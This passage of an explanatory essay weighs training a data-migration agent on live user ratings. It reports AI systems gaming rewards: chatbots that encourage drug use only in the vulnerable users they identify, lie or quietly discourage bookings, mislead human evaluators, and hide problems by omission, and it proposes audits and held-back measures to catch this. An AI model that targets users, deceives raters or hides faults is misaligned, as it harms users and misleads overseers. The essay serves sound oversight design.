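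In a setting that resembled therapy, some simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful plans, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background and encouraged their plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It did so even when the background did not describe them as gullible. Larger models may be better at recognizing such users, since *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* attributes their greater sycophancy to a better ability to infer what a user believes.

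The obvious countermeasures did not work reliably. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned instead to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration, and they showed none when 2% of users were vulnerable.

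All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. The conversations were only one or two turns long. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the chatbot did not become noticeably more harmful. The study therefore shows what a model can learn from ratings of this kind, but not how often a model would learn it with real users or over 400 steps.

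In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people as judges. They trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human judgement. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. They approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training than before, although it was hardly more correct. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

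ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* disputes these results. It argues that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and that these bugs may account for much of the effect. After correcting one of the experiments, the critics found no evidence for the original claim. They still agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The numbers in Wen and colleagues are therefore a poor basis for predicting how training on thumbs ratings would affect a migration agent. The argument for caution has to rest on the incentive and on the cases from ChatGPT and Meta.

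### Is each exploit a bug report?

After the GPT-4o update, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the InstructGPT paper, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he doesn't think anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, argued that a model that cheats on a mathematics test does little damage, but one trained on users' reactions will learn to manipulate users.

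Jackson and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They agree that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every part of the product's software affects the reward. But they argue that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and are less likely to tolerate cheating. Each exploit is therefore a bug report that Cursor can use to improve its training.

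This argument holds for exploits that users notice. An agent that makes broken tool calls gets nothing done, so its users have good reason to complain. But even in Cursor's own example of the deferred edits, the company caught the problem through its monitoring rather than through user complaints.

Ratings reward exploits that few users notice. Suppose a new exploit spoils 10,000 migrations and only a tenth of the users notice. At the earlier response rates of 1% for satisfied users and 5% for dissatisfied users, the 1,000 who notice leave 50 thumbs-down and the 9,000 who miss it leave 90 thumbs-up. The spoiled migrations then get 64% thumbs-up, compared with 44% overall, so training reinforces the exploit. If nine tenths of users noticed, only 2% of the ratings would be thumbs-up and the exploit would soon disappear. At these response rates, the exploit gets above-average ratings whenever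 fewer than 20% of users notice it.

Training on live ratings therefore removes only the exploits that users can see. Cursor's view fits Tab, where a user sees the whole suggestion before accepting it. Lowe's caution seems more appropriate for a migration that someone judges from the agent's closing report.

### Audits and outcomes outside the reward

The first check is to repeat the expert audit for each major version, using a random sample that includes episodes nobody rated. If an exploit occurs in 2% of episodes, as in the experiment with vulnerable users, a sample of 149 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. Assuming four hours per episode, experts would need about 600 hours to audit the sample, which is far too long to repeat for every five-hour checkpoint.

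Audits are better for finding unknown exploits than for ranking versions. With 150 episodes from each of two versions and a success rate of around 80%, an audit can reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more. It can also miss behaviour aimed at particular users. Williams and colleagues exposed such behaviour in their model by giving it conversations that differed only in the user's character. A developer could likewise have the agent run the same practice migration for an expert who asks detailed questions and for a trusting user who asks none, then compare the reports.

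The second check is to keep at least one measure of success out of the reward. A developer who has added record counts to the reward could hold back a comparison of the old and new pipelines' monthly totals. If the counts improve but the totals do not, the agent has probably learned to improve the counts without improving the pipeline. Cursor's published results are weaker evidence of this kind because part of Composer's reward came from its edits, and one of the reported gains was in how many edits survived.

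A held-back measure loses its value if the developer uses it to choose among many checkpoints. A five-hour cycle produces about 34 checkpoints a week. Even if they are all equally good, the highest score will be about two standard errors above the average by chance. The developer should look at this measure rarely and use other tests to choose between checkpoints.

### Behaviour rates and limits on training

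The third check is to count how often the agent takes actions such as asking questions, editing files, skipping tests or ending an episode without requesting a rating. The counts can include unrated episodes, so the samples are large. About 1,300 replies from each model would have been enough to detect the rise in "bye" from 0.72% to 2.0% at the usual statistical standard. That rise had already occurred in the model with the lower weight on hearts, which Han and colleagues considered a healthy compromise and in which they saw none of the other model's repetitive goodbyes.

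The developer can find candidates for this list before training by comparing approved and rejected episodes. In Han and colleagues' data, the link between "bye" and hearts was visible in advance. Nie and colleagues routinely track features that are more common in preferred replies, such as length, emojis and stock phrases. They also found that causes other than the reward model can make such a feature more common. When they removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it imitated earlier messages in the conversation.

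Counting works only for behaviour that someone has thought to define. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a subtler form of sycophancy, in which a model never openly agrees with the user but supports their view by leaving out counterevidence. A closing report that omits the skipped records would be similar, and no list of stock phrases would detect it.

The fourth check is to limit how far training goes. After version 12, Meta decided that a new model should win no more than 65% of comparisons with its predecessor according to the reward model, and ideally about 60%. Meta also treats a large gap between the results on user traffic and internal traffic as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. The 65% limit comes from a handful of chat models, so an agent developer would have to find a different one by experiment.

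Small changes that each stay within a per-release limit can also add up to a large drift. If each of ten versions wins 60% of comparisons with the one before, and the gains add up on the log-odds scale, the tenth wins 98% against the original. On Cursor's schedule, ten releases could take about two days. The developer should also compare each version with a fixed older one.

If the reward is a weighted sum of hearts and helpfulness, enough hearts can make up for a less helpful answer. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when predicted helpfulness is already high. For the migration, a thumbs-up could count only if the number of records matches or the report explains the difference.

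Releases should also be slow enough for failures to surface. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but restoring an old migration agent doesn't bring back the records the new one has already lost. If a product starts 100 migrations a day and its failures take eleven days to appear, a faulty version will have handled 1,100 migrations before anyone knows, or 55 if the developer first gives it only 5% of the work.

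### Objective, ranking aid or alarm

Even with these checks, the developer has to decide what role the ratings should play. Ratings can be the training objective when there are many users who see all of the work and respond quickly, as with Cursor Tab. A two-day migration meets none of these conditions.

A more modest use of ratings is to help rank work that has already passed other tests. After version 12, Meta used predicted thumbs-up only to rank replies for training. The developer of a migration agent could have it attempt a practice task eight times, discard every attempt that loses data, and use predicted ratings to choose among the rest. The agent can still learn to write pleasing reports, but only from attempts that lost no data. If the tests miss a fault, the ranking may favour the attempt that hides it best.

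A developer can also use ratings only to flag episodes for expert review. A thumbs-down then prompts a review, while a thumbs-up has no effect on training, so the agent gains nothing directly from pleasing users. OpenAI considers a thumbs-down a fairly reliable sign that something went wrong, and in the earlier calculation it raised the probability of bad work from 20% to 72%. However, if the developer trains the agent only on the failures that users report, the unreported ones remain, so the random audits are still necessary.

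Ratings can play different roles in different parts of the same agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that companies usually confine reinforcement learning to a narrow component and leave the surrounding system in place. In the migration, ratings could determine how often the agent sends routine progress messages, since the user reads them and knows whether they were a nuisance. Ratings should not determine how the agent handles malformed records or whether it mentions them.
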